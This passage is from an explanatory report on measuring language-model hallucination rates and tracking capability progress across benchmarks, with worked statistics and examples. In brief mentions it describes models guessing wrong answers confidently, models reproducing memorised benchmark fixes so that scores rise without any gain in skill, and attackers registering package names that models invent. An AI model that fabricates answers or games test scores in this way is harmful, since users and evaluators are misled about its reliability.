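The correction can also make a comparison between models worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures graders by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading one model's answers and 0.09 when grading another's. The correction divides by this score, so a score near zero magnifies any mistake. When Fiedler applied one model's calibration to both, the comparison could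 favor the wrong model with high apparent confidence. An assessor should therefore check the grader separately on each model's answers.

Fiedler found that the PPI++ method was more stable. It starts from the human grades and uses the model's grades only to adjust them. Lee and colleagues object that such methods can be biased when the mix of hand-checked answers differs from the mix of test answers.

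### Sampling error

Suppose perfect graders find 20 hallucinations in answers to 500 questions, a rate of 4%. Another 500 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different number. The usual 95% confidence interval is

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of questions)

which here is 4 ± 1.7 points. If an assessor repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, and a margin of half a point would take about 5,900. The Wilson interval, which works better for low rates, runs from 2.6% to 6.1% in this example.

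The simple formula fails when a test finds no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A model with no errors in 300 trials could still have a true rate of about 1%, or 1,000 false answers a year for an insurer that handles 100,000 questions. The same rule applies to a grader: if people recheck 100 answers that it passed and find nothing wrong, about 3% of the passed answers could still be hallucinations.

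These formulas assume that the trials are independent, but claims from the same conversation are not. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations of three questions each and judged up to 1,500 claims from 100 conversations in each of three subjects. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later. If claims in the same conversation had a correlation of 0.1, the 1,500 claims would give only as much precision as about 625 independent ones. Niwa and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole questions instead of individual claims, since their 1,913 claims came from only 85 questions.

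### Wrong answer keys

A perfect model would still appear to make errors if the answer key were wrong. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, while GPT-5 with web search gets 95.1% right. More than half of its remaining errors could therefore be due to faulty questions.

When Haas and colleagues built SimpleQA Verified, they tracked how each change affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score. The model scored 54.0% on the 1,218 questions they had before checking the answer key. They then corrected some answers, removed 145 questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources, and accepted numerical answers within a margin. Under the original key, an answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle was wrong because the official figure was 2,111,578. These changes raised the score to 58.4%. To keep the test difficult, they then dropped 73 questions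 that leading models could all answer, and the score fell to 55.6%. The final score is close to the 55.1% on the original SimpleQA only because several large changes nearly canceled out.

The harder a question is, the harder it is to write correctly. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge. It approved 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left the other 689 unresolved. Eight models scored on average 7 to 10 points higher on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes models, and they used models' answers to help find faulty questions. That method could bias the new answer key toward answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions.

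*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors that later benchmarks had copied from older ones, along with faulty automatic labels and questions that had no single best answer. Some answer keys also go out of date. Niwa and colleagues recorded the date on which each label was correct because the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time.

### Test conditions and real use

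A hallucination rate can be accurate for the test but a poor guide to how often customers will see hallucinations. Fan and colleagues asked models for detailed answers with citations and counted a claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. For coding, they counted whole responses that contained invented packages or functions. The table shows the rates they found for two models, with and without web search.

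| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus's average hallucination rate, but Opus's rate in coding rose slightly, as did GPT-5.2's on legal cases. On research questions, search reduced the share of Opus's claims that cited papers incorrectly from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still included details that the cited paper did not support.

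Reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before answering, affects some models more than others. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 also changes little across its three highest settings, with net scores of 64, 65 and 67 on Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test.

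The hallucination rate also varies by programming language. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented 5.1% of the packages it named in Python and 1.7% in JavaScript.

Question difficulty can have a much larger effect. Without search, the GPT-5 models hallucinate in about 1% of claims on LongFact, which covers well-documented topics. On Fan and colleagues' questions, GPT-5 with reasoning averaged 64.8%. The citation requirement and the stricter checking explain some of this gap, but neither figure is the rate a customer would see. That rate is an average over the questions customers ask, weighted by how common they are. If 95% of an insurer's questions are routine and the model gets 1% of those wrong, while the other 5% are obscure and it gets 60% of those wrong, the overall rate is about 4%. A test of only the obscure questions would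 give a rate of 60%.

Testers choose hard questions because easy ones no longer distinguish between the best models, but this can favor some models. Haas and colleagues preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. On the resulting test, GPT-4o and two later Claude models scored 3.5 to 4.4 points lower than on the original SimpleQA, while o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. The filter may have lowered the scores of the models it used and closely related models.

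A test can also make a model look more reliable than it is. Fan and colleagues found that models often abstained when asked about invented artworks and papers, but guessed when asked about obscure real ones. A low hallucination rate on invented names, such as those in PhantomBench, is therefore weak evidence that a model is reliable on obscure facts. The models they tested also hallucinated more as conversations about legal cases went on, which a test of single questions would miss.

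### What to publish with a rate

An assessor who publishes a rate should state at least the following, shown here for the insurer's Model B:

- the number of wrong answers, the total and the abstentions, which were 8 wrong out of 400 questions, or 2%, with 52 declined
- the 95% interval, which is 1.0% to 3.9%, and whether it allows for grader error as well as chance
- the snapshot, instructions, documents, search tools, reasoning effort and number of attempts
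- where the questions came from, what language they were in and whether anyone had removed the easy ones
- who wrote the answer key, which policy documents they used and the date on which the answers were correct
- who or what graded the answers, how many of Model B's own answers people checked by hand, and the sensitivity and specificity they found

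## Do newer models hallucinate less?

On hard factual questions, the best models of late 2026 give fewer wrong answers than the best of late 2025. Some improved by gaining knowledge and others by abstaining more often, but several of the most knowledgeable models have become more likely to guess. On a test dating from 2024 that counts invented software packages, newer commercial models do only about as well as older ones.

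A fair comparison over time needs the same questions, instructions and grader. Testers change all three, usually for good reasons, so the measured hallucination rate can rise or fall even when the models have not changed.

### Factual questions, November 2025 to September 2026

The first edition of AA-Omniscience, which had 6,000 questions on exact facts, ran for almost a year. When Jackson and colleagues launched it, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. The leader, Claude Opus 4.1, had a net score (right answers minus wrong ones, per 100 questions) only slightly above 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer, it gave wrong answers to a little over a quarter. The rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high.

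By September 2026, models from three companies had net scores of 42 or 43. In the table, the share of wrong answers is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not get right. The shares for Opus 4.1 are estimates based on its hallucination rate and net score.

| Model | Results from | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Nov 2025 | about 34% | about 32% | 48% | just above 0 |
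| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | early 2026 | 54% | 40% | 88% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Sept 2026 | 65% | 22% | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sept 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | 63% | 19% | 51% | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Sept 2026 | 50% | 8% | 15% | 42 |

Anthropic's models improved by answering more questions correctly. Between Opus 4.1 and Fable 5.1, the share of right answers roughly doubled and the share of wrong answers fell by about a quarter, yet the hallucination rate rose from 48% to 73%. The rate rose because it counts wrong answers as a share of only the questions a model doesn't get right, and that group shrank faster than the number of wrong answers. Fable 5.1 failed to get 33 questions in 100 right, compared with about 66 for Opus 4.1, but it gave wrong answers to most of the 33 instead of declining to answer.

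Google's models improved by abstaining more often. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered slightly more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Argon but gave about five times as many wrong answers. (The newsletter article that reported Gemini 3 Pro Preview's results, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defined the hallucination rate as a share of all answers, which can't be correct because 54% right and 88% wrong would add up to 142%.) The model between them, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 55% right and about 22% wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Argon's accuracy was 5 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, so its higher net score came entirely from giving fewer wrong answers.

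OpenAI's models improved in both accuracy and hallucination rate. GPT-5 answered at most half the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of about 80% or more, while GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly and had a rate of 51%.

A new version can also guess more than the one it replaces. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. It gave about two more right answers and two more wrong ones per 100 questions than Fable 5, which left the net score level. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had found that Claude Opus 5 was 7 points more accurate than Opus 4.8 but had a hallucination rate 14 points higher, at 50%. Those figures imply that Opus 5 gave more wrong answers overall, unless Opus 4.8 got more than 75% of the questions right, which no model did on this edition.

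According to Artificial Analysis, the lowest hallucination rate on the first edition was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A model that small knows few of the answers, so it must have declined to answer almost every question. Its low rate isn't evidence of progress, and a chart of the lowest rate at each date would be misleading for the same reason.

The grader also changed during the year. When Fable 5 came out in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it a net score of 40, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a hallucination rate of 55%. On August 6, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with GPT-5.6 Luna. By September, Fable 5's net score was 43 and its hallucination rate was 64%.

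The June figures imply that Fable 5 got about 61% right and 21% wrong, against 65% and 22% in September. The new grader probably gave full credit to answers that the old one had called partial or not attempted. This made the hallucination rate look 9 points worse, although the model gave only slightly more wrong answers. The effect is too small to explain a rise in the best net score from about 0 to 43, but it is larger than many of the differences between successive versions.

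When Anthropic's safety filters flag a question sent to Fable 5, an older Claude model answers it instead. This happened in about 8% of tasks when Artificial Analysis first ran Fable 5 on its full set of benchmarks. The score therefore measures the system that customers use, rather than Fable 5 alone, and could change if Anthropic adjusted the filters.

### The October 2026 edition

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis cut the test to 3,000 questions. It removed questions that nearly all of the best models could answer, along with the 600 it had published with the first edition. It also added new questions and fixed ambiguous or faulty ones. Most models' net scores fell as a result, although no model had become worse.

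Suppose a model gets 3,900 of 6,000 questions right and 1,260 wrong, for a net score of 44. The tester then removes 2,000 easy questions, of which the model had 1,900 right and 60 wrong. The model now has 2,000 right and 1,200 wrong out of 4,000, so its net score falls to 20, even though its answers have not changed. Its hallucination rate is 60% before and after, because that rate leaves out the questions a model gets right.

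GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate stayed about the same, at 51% on the old edition and 50% on the new one, but Argon's fell from 15% to 4%, and its net score rose from 42 to 46. The repairs may explain the difference. Faulty questions could account for most of the errors of a model that gives only 8 wrong answers per 100 questions, whereas a model that guesses often also makes many real errors.

The new edition allows a cleaner comparison, though over a much shorter period. The table shows its results for four models, again with the share of wrong answers calculated from the other figures.

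| Model and reasoning effort | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | about 57% | 67 |

The best net score rose from 54 in late October, when Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported Carbon's results, to Fable 5.2's 67 in December. The difference between Fable 5.2's accuracy and its net score, both reported by Artificial Analysis, means that it answered 12 questions in 100 wrongly. It didn't answer 21 in 100 correctly, so even the model with the best net score gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. That puts its hallucination rate at about 57%, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding.

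The hallucination rates for Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 come from different editions of the test, so the apparent drop from Fable 5.1's 73% may not be an improvement. Fable 5.2 scored higher than Opus 5.5 on the same edition because it could answer more of the questions. It got about 14 more right per 100 and 5 fewer wrong, but its hallucination rate was no lower.

Carbon followed the pattern of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. It was 10 points more accurate than Argon, but its hallucination rate was 11%, compared with Argon's 4%. At medium effort, Carbon's rate was also about 4%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) described this as hallucinating 4.2% of the time. But Carbon hallucinated on 4.2% of the questions it did not get right, or about 2% of all questions, and this figure does not apply to Carbon at high effort.

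Which of these models is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right answer does. Fable 5.2 is best when the harm is less than about 3 times the good, Carbon at high effort is best from about 3 to 4 times, and Argon is best above that.

Future comparisons on this edition will have to allow for contamination, because some of its questions are public and may end up in training data. At launch, 86 models scored almost the same on the public questions as on the private ones, with an average difference of 0.2 points. If a later model does much better on the public questions, they were probably in its training data.

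### Invented software packages

Programmers install packages (ready-made code) by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If models keep inventing the same package name, an attacker can register it and wait for someone to install the package, an attack security researchers call slopsquatting.

Spracklen and colleagues measured the problem in 2024, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. In April 2026, Churilov ran the same prompts once on each of five newer models and collected 199,840 responses. About half of the prompts came from the programming site Stack Overflow, and a language model had written the rest.

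| Model | Prompts refused | Invented share of package mentions | Responses with an invented package | Share of mentions in the earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.80% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.0% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 5.89% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.5% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 6.10% |

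All five newer models fall between the best model of 2024 and that year's commercial average. The differences between Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini could be due to chance.

The last column comes from earlier versions of the paper, for which Churilov looked names up in package lists from 2025. For the November 2026 version, he checked the names against the live registries, using two methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as invented only if no check found it, or if someone had registered it after the model wrote it.

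The largest correction was for import names. Python programmers install a package called scikit-learn, for example, but import it as "sklearn". Earlier versions of the paper had counted some correct code of this kind as hallucination. Together, the corrections lowered each model's rate by about a fifth.

However, the 2024 figures come from the older method. If it overstated them by a fifth too, the 2024 commercial average would be about 4.2% and GPT-4 Turbo's rate about 2.9%, which is lower than that of any of the five newer models. The correction might be smaller, since outdated package lists caused some of the 2026 errors, but these were a minor part. The 2024 prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them. Both problems would make the newer models look better than they are, so the finding that commercial models did not improve is fairly secure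 for the models Churilov tested. It doesn't cover models released since, or coding agents that can look up a package before using it.

The improvement among open models is larger but harder to interpret. DeepSeek V3.2 has a hallucination rate of 4.80%, far below the 2024 average of 21.7% for open models. But it is one of the strongest open models, and Churilov warns that smaller ones may still have rates like those of 2024.

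The ranking also depends on whether the rate is calculated per package mentioned or per response. GPT-5.4-mini is the worst of the five models per package but the best per response, mainly because it refused 31.5% of the prompts and a refusal contains no packages. Excluding refusals, its rate per response is 3.1%, higher than Haiku 4.5's 2.4% and DeepSeek's 2.7%. Haiku 4.5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on all these measures, although it is older and smaller.

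The choice of prompts made more difference than the choice of model. On the two sets of Stack Overflow prompts, the models together invented 2.3% and 3.1% of the packages they mentioned, compared with 4.8% and 5.4% on the two sets that a model had written. All five models did worse in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of what Spracklen and colleagues found in 2024.

All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of any of the models. A list of the shared names was public by mistake from April 30 to November 7, 2026, which allowed Churilov to test whether publication attracts attackers. In about six months, people registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished names, about 1% of each group. The test was too small to detect a rise to less than about 10%. One of the unpublished names contained malware, and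 at least 23 other names suggested by the models had hosted malware in the past.

### When the older model did better

In April 2025, OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini reported that both hallucinated more than an older model, o1, on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The hallucination rates were 33% for o3, 48% for o4-mini and 16% for o1. All three are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and many people concluded that reasoning made hallucination worse. But o3 also got more questions right than o1, 59% to 47%, so it was attempting more of them. The smaller o4-mini got only 36% right, fewer than o1, even though it hallucinated more.

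The rise did not last. In the SimpleQA comparison by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini gave far fewer wrong answers than its predecessor, o4-mini, mainly because it abstained more. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reported that the share of claims with errors was 65% lower for GPT-5 than for o3 on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, with web browsing on. System cards are useful for comparisons like this because the developer runs both models on the same prompts, but the developer also chooses the prompts and can drop a test from the next card.

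Small open models have also got worse in some cases. Jung and Gonen asked six of them about terms and entities that do not exist, using the same queries and grader for all. Gemma 3, released in 2025, answered as if the thing existed 73.3% of the time, while none of the others, including its predecessor Gemma 2, exceeded 33.9%. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, both from 2024, had the lowest rates, at 7.3% and 9.1%, so the newer Qwen 3 also did worse than its predecessor. In both the Gemma and Qwen families, the newer model is slightly larger, which ought to have helped it.

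### Summaries and news answers

Vectara's leaderboard for document summaries has a break like the one in AA-Omniscience. In November 2025 the company replaced its documents with a larger and harder set, so rates from before and after that date are not comparable. A model's rate on the old documents can look much better than a stronger model's rate on the new set.

Public broadcasters have twice tested how well AI assistants answer questions about the news. In a study published in February 2025, BBC journalists found significant problems in 51% of answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. That October, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in which journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries found significant problems in 45% of answers from the same four assistants. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the second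 study added many countries and languages. "Significant problems" also included poor sourcing and missing context, not just inaccuracy. Only 20% of answers in the second study had major problems with accuracy, and those included both outdated and invented information.

### Invented citations in court

The most visible count of hallucinations comes from the courts. By June 2026, according to Voss, a public tracker had found 1,598 US cases with citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one, the court imposed sanctions of more than $110,000 on lawyers who cited 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations.

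An eightfold rise in a year is not enough to show that models are getting much worse at law, because the count depends on people as well as the model. It reflects how often the model invents a citation, but also how many filings people write with AI, how often lawyers fail to remove invented citations, and how often an opponent or judge notices them.

Suppose that in one year people write 100,000 filings with AI, 1% reach the court with an invented citation, and someone notices 20% of those. The tracker records 200 cases. The next year there are a million such filings, 0.5% reach the court with an invented citation, and someone notices 28% of those because judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look. The tracker records 1,400 new cases, even though the share of filings with an invented citation has halved.

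These numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real ones. The tracker also counts a case with one invented citation the same as a case with 15. To find out whether newer models invent fewer citations, an assessor would have to give successive models the same legal questions and look up every case they cite. To find out whether courts are receiving a higher proportion of bad filings, a researcher would need a random sample of filings from each year, including those nobody had complained about.

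## How can an assessor tell whether a new model is better than the last?

An assessor who gives two successive models the same questions has to decide whether the difference in their scores is more than luck. A short calculation can settle this. Tracking progress over years is harder, because most tests become too easy for the best models, and testers then replace those tests.

### Two models on the same tasks

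Suppose an old model solves 350 of 500 tasks, or 70%, and a new one solves 370, or 74%. If the assessor treats these as two separate samples, each score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/500, and the variance of the difference is the sum of the two. The 95% margin is then

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/500 + 0.74 × 0.26/500) = 5.6 points

The new model is ahead by 4 ± 5.6 points, so it could be slightly worse than the old one.

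But both models attempted the same tasks, and this calculation ignores that. Suppose the results line up as follows.

| | New model solves | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model solves | 320 | 30 |
| Old model fails | 50 | 100 |

Give each task +1 if only the new model solved it, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 if they had the same result. The average is (50 − 30)/500, or 4 points, as before. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, which is 80/500 − 0.04² = 0.1584. The margin is now

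1.96 × √(0.1584/500) = 3.5 points

The interval around the paired difference, 4 ± 3.5 points, excludes zero. A second check uses only the 80 tasks on which the models disagreed, which split 50 to 30. If the models were equally good, each of these tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 3% of the time.

Pairing helps because a task that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. It helps less when the models' failures overlap less. If the new model had solved 100 tasks that the old one failed, and the old one had solved 80 that the new one failed, the scores would still be 74% and 70%, but the margin of error would be 5.2 points. An assessor therefore needs the results for every task, but developers often publish only the totals.

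The task-by-task results also include the 30 tasks that the old model solved and the new one failed. If most of those were questions about flood damage, an insurer might not want the upgrade. Some of the losses will be due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a model solves a certain task 60% of the time, two runs will give different results on it 48% of the time. Running the old model twice shows how many differences to expect from chance alone.

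Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Repeated runs average out the random variation in a model's answers to each question, but the result still depends on which questions the test's makers chose. Epoch's charts show an interval of one standard error either side of the score, about half the width of a 95% interval.

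A developer that compares two equally good models on 20 benchmarks should expect about one difference to be significant at the 95% level by chance. An assessor should be suspicious of an announcement that mentions only the benchmarks where scores rose.

### A composite index

Artificial Analysis averages many tests into one number, the Intelligence Index:

index = sum of (weight × score)

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists these weights for the current version, 5.0.1.

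| Test | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Completes business projects from large sets of files | 15% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of open-source projects | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Does scientific work at a command line | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Does other technical work at a command line | 10% |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% |
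| HLE-Diamond | Answers expert questions | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Recalls exact facts | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, 100% minus hallucination rate | Avoids wrong answers when it doesn't know | 5% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Runs workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 5% |

AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head results, as in chess. Artificial Analysis converts the rating to a percentage with (Elo − 500)/2,000, limits it to between 0 and 100%, and freezes it when it adds the model. A rating of 1,500 becomes 50% and adds 7.5 points to the index.

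In November 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 an index score of 65. The score is a convenient summary, but different weights would change it and possibly the ranking. Fable 5.2's net score on AA-Omniscience is 21 points above Gemini 4 Argon's, but that test separates them by only about half a point in the index, where Fable 5.2 gains about 3.1 points over Argon for accuracy and loses about 2.7 for hallucination. A buyer who cares mainly about false answers should look at the separate results.

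The index has also changed so much that none of the ten tests in its January 2026 version remains in its original form. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the version in use when it came out in June. A week later, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 4.1, on which the same model scored 60. A chart of the headline scores would show 64.9 for Fable 5 in June and 65 for Fable 5.2 in November, as if there had been no progress in five months.

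### A scale fitted across many benchmarks

Percentages also distort progress on a single, unchanged test. A model can gain ten points by going from 50% to 60%, but one already at 95% has only five left to gain, however much it improves. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together.

The statistical model comes from educational testing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a related index of mathematics questions:

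chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If *a* is 1, successive one-unit rises in ability take the chance to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, so steady progress in ability looks like a slowdown in percentages. The ECI applies the same approach to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

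The formula also lets assessors compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose model X scores 50% on an old benchmark, Y scores 90% on the old one and 50% on a new one, and Z scores 90% on the new one. With *a* equal to 1 for both benchmarks, a score of 50% means that ability equals difficulty, and a score of 90% means that ability is 2.2 units above difficulty. So Y is 2.2 units above X and Z is 2.2 above Y, which puts Z 4.4 above X. Any peculiarity in Y's results carries over to the comparison between X and Z.

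Epoch AI scales its capabilities index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Among models released by mid-June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 (interval 158.4 to 170.3) and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 (interval 158.2 to 169.2). The intervals overlap almost entirely, so the 0.3-point gap is far too small to rank the two models. GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months.

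The ECI gives each model one score, so GPT-5.5 gets 158.6 in Epoch's data at both low and extra-high reasoning effort. A buyer can't use it to find out how much performance they would lose with a cheaper setting. The single score also assumes that one kind of ability explains most results, so a model that is excellent at code and mediocre at law can get the same score as one that is fairly good at both.

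Epoch used the ECI and three other measures to test whether progress had sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones. On three measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for models that reason before answering and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It was based on WeirdML, a machine-learning test that gives a model five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools. The three measures that showed acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can therefore train models directly on such tasks.

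### The length of task a model can complete

METR, the nonprofit that studies AI agents, expresses ability in hours. It times skilled people on a set of software and reasoning tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve of this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete a task, and *k* is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time people took on a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

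The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and the model may finish it much faster. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for paid work. If *h* is four hours and *k* is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks but only 20% of 16-hour tasks. For a client who needs 80% reliability, the model is suitable only for tasks that take a person an hour or less.

In METR's original trend, time horizons doubled about every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* reported that, in METR's revised estimates, the horizons of recent models doubled closer to every 3.5 months, or more than tenfold growth a year. It warned that the faster growth could be an artifact of the tasks METR chose, which mostly involve coding, a skill that developers concentrate on.

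By February 2026, METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test new models. That month, it first estimated the task length at which Claude Opus 4.6 fails half the time as 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. Such an estimate requires plenty of tasks that the model fails, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones in the set. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that this made it impossible to know whether the apparent acceleration was real. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

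Longer tasks would help with the upper limit, but they wouldn't answer the newsletter's other objection. METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, and much of what people do at work is none of these. A 14-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can replace an employee for two days.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more general criticism that no measure of AI capability has equal units, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. A rise from 50% to 60% is slightly larger in percentage points than one from 90% to 99%, but on the fitted scale, with *a* equal to 1, the second rise is almost six times as large. An assessor can still rank two models, because a ranking needs no units, but the criticism matters a lot for any claim that progress has doubled in speed.

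### What breaks a series

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it can't separate them. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gives the example of AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, on which GPT-5.2 scored 96.9% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 96.7%. One problem is worth 3.3 points, so a gap of 0.2 points doesn't show which model is better. Artificial Analysis removed AIME from its index in January 2026, along with two other tests that the best models had largely mastered.

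Contamination, when test material appears in a model's training data, can raise a score without any gain in skill. It was one reason SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding benchmark of 2025, was retired. The benchmark has 500 real bug reports from public software projects. A model writes a fix for each, and automatic tests check whether it works. The original fixes are also public, so they can end up in training data.

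In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped to create SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. It also audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved reliably and found serious faults in 59% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. Often the fault was that the tests rejected correct solutions. The best published score at the time was about 81%, and a model that solved everything except the faulty problems would score 84%. Beyond that point, a model that remembered the exact fix the tests required could outscore one that wrote a different fix that worked.

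Small changes to the test setup can also move scores. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis raised the time limit for running code in SciCode, a scientific programming test, from 60 seconds to 300, because the old limit had failed correct programs that ran slowly. When it replaced Terminal-Bench Hard in June, it raised the number of steps a model could take from 100 to 250 and removed a cap on how much text the model could read. Artificial Analysis says new graders in August slightly raised scores across the index. Outsiders can correct for such changes only if the tester publishes them, and Epoch complains that many testers don't even report the prompt they used.

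Revising a benchmark also means that new scores can't be compared directly with old ones, as happened when AA-Omniscience changed in October 2026. An assessor can link the two sets of scores by running several models on both versions, much as statisticians link price indexes when the basket of goods changes. Fable 5's drop from 64.9 to 60 suggests that a score of 60 on version 4.1 corresponds to about 65 on the previous version, but one model isn't enough because a new version may suit some models better than others. It also helps to keep testing an old model snapshot as a fixed reference for as long as its developer keeps it available.

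### When an older model answers for the new one

Fable 5's safety filters, which checked each prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering, raised a different problem for testers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's apps passed flagged prompts to Claude Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch only in a separate log. Testers who connected directly got a refusal, and could either send the prompt to Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure.

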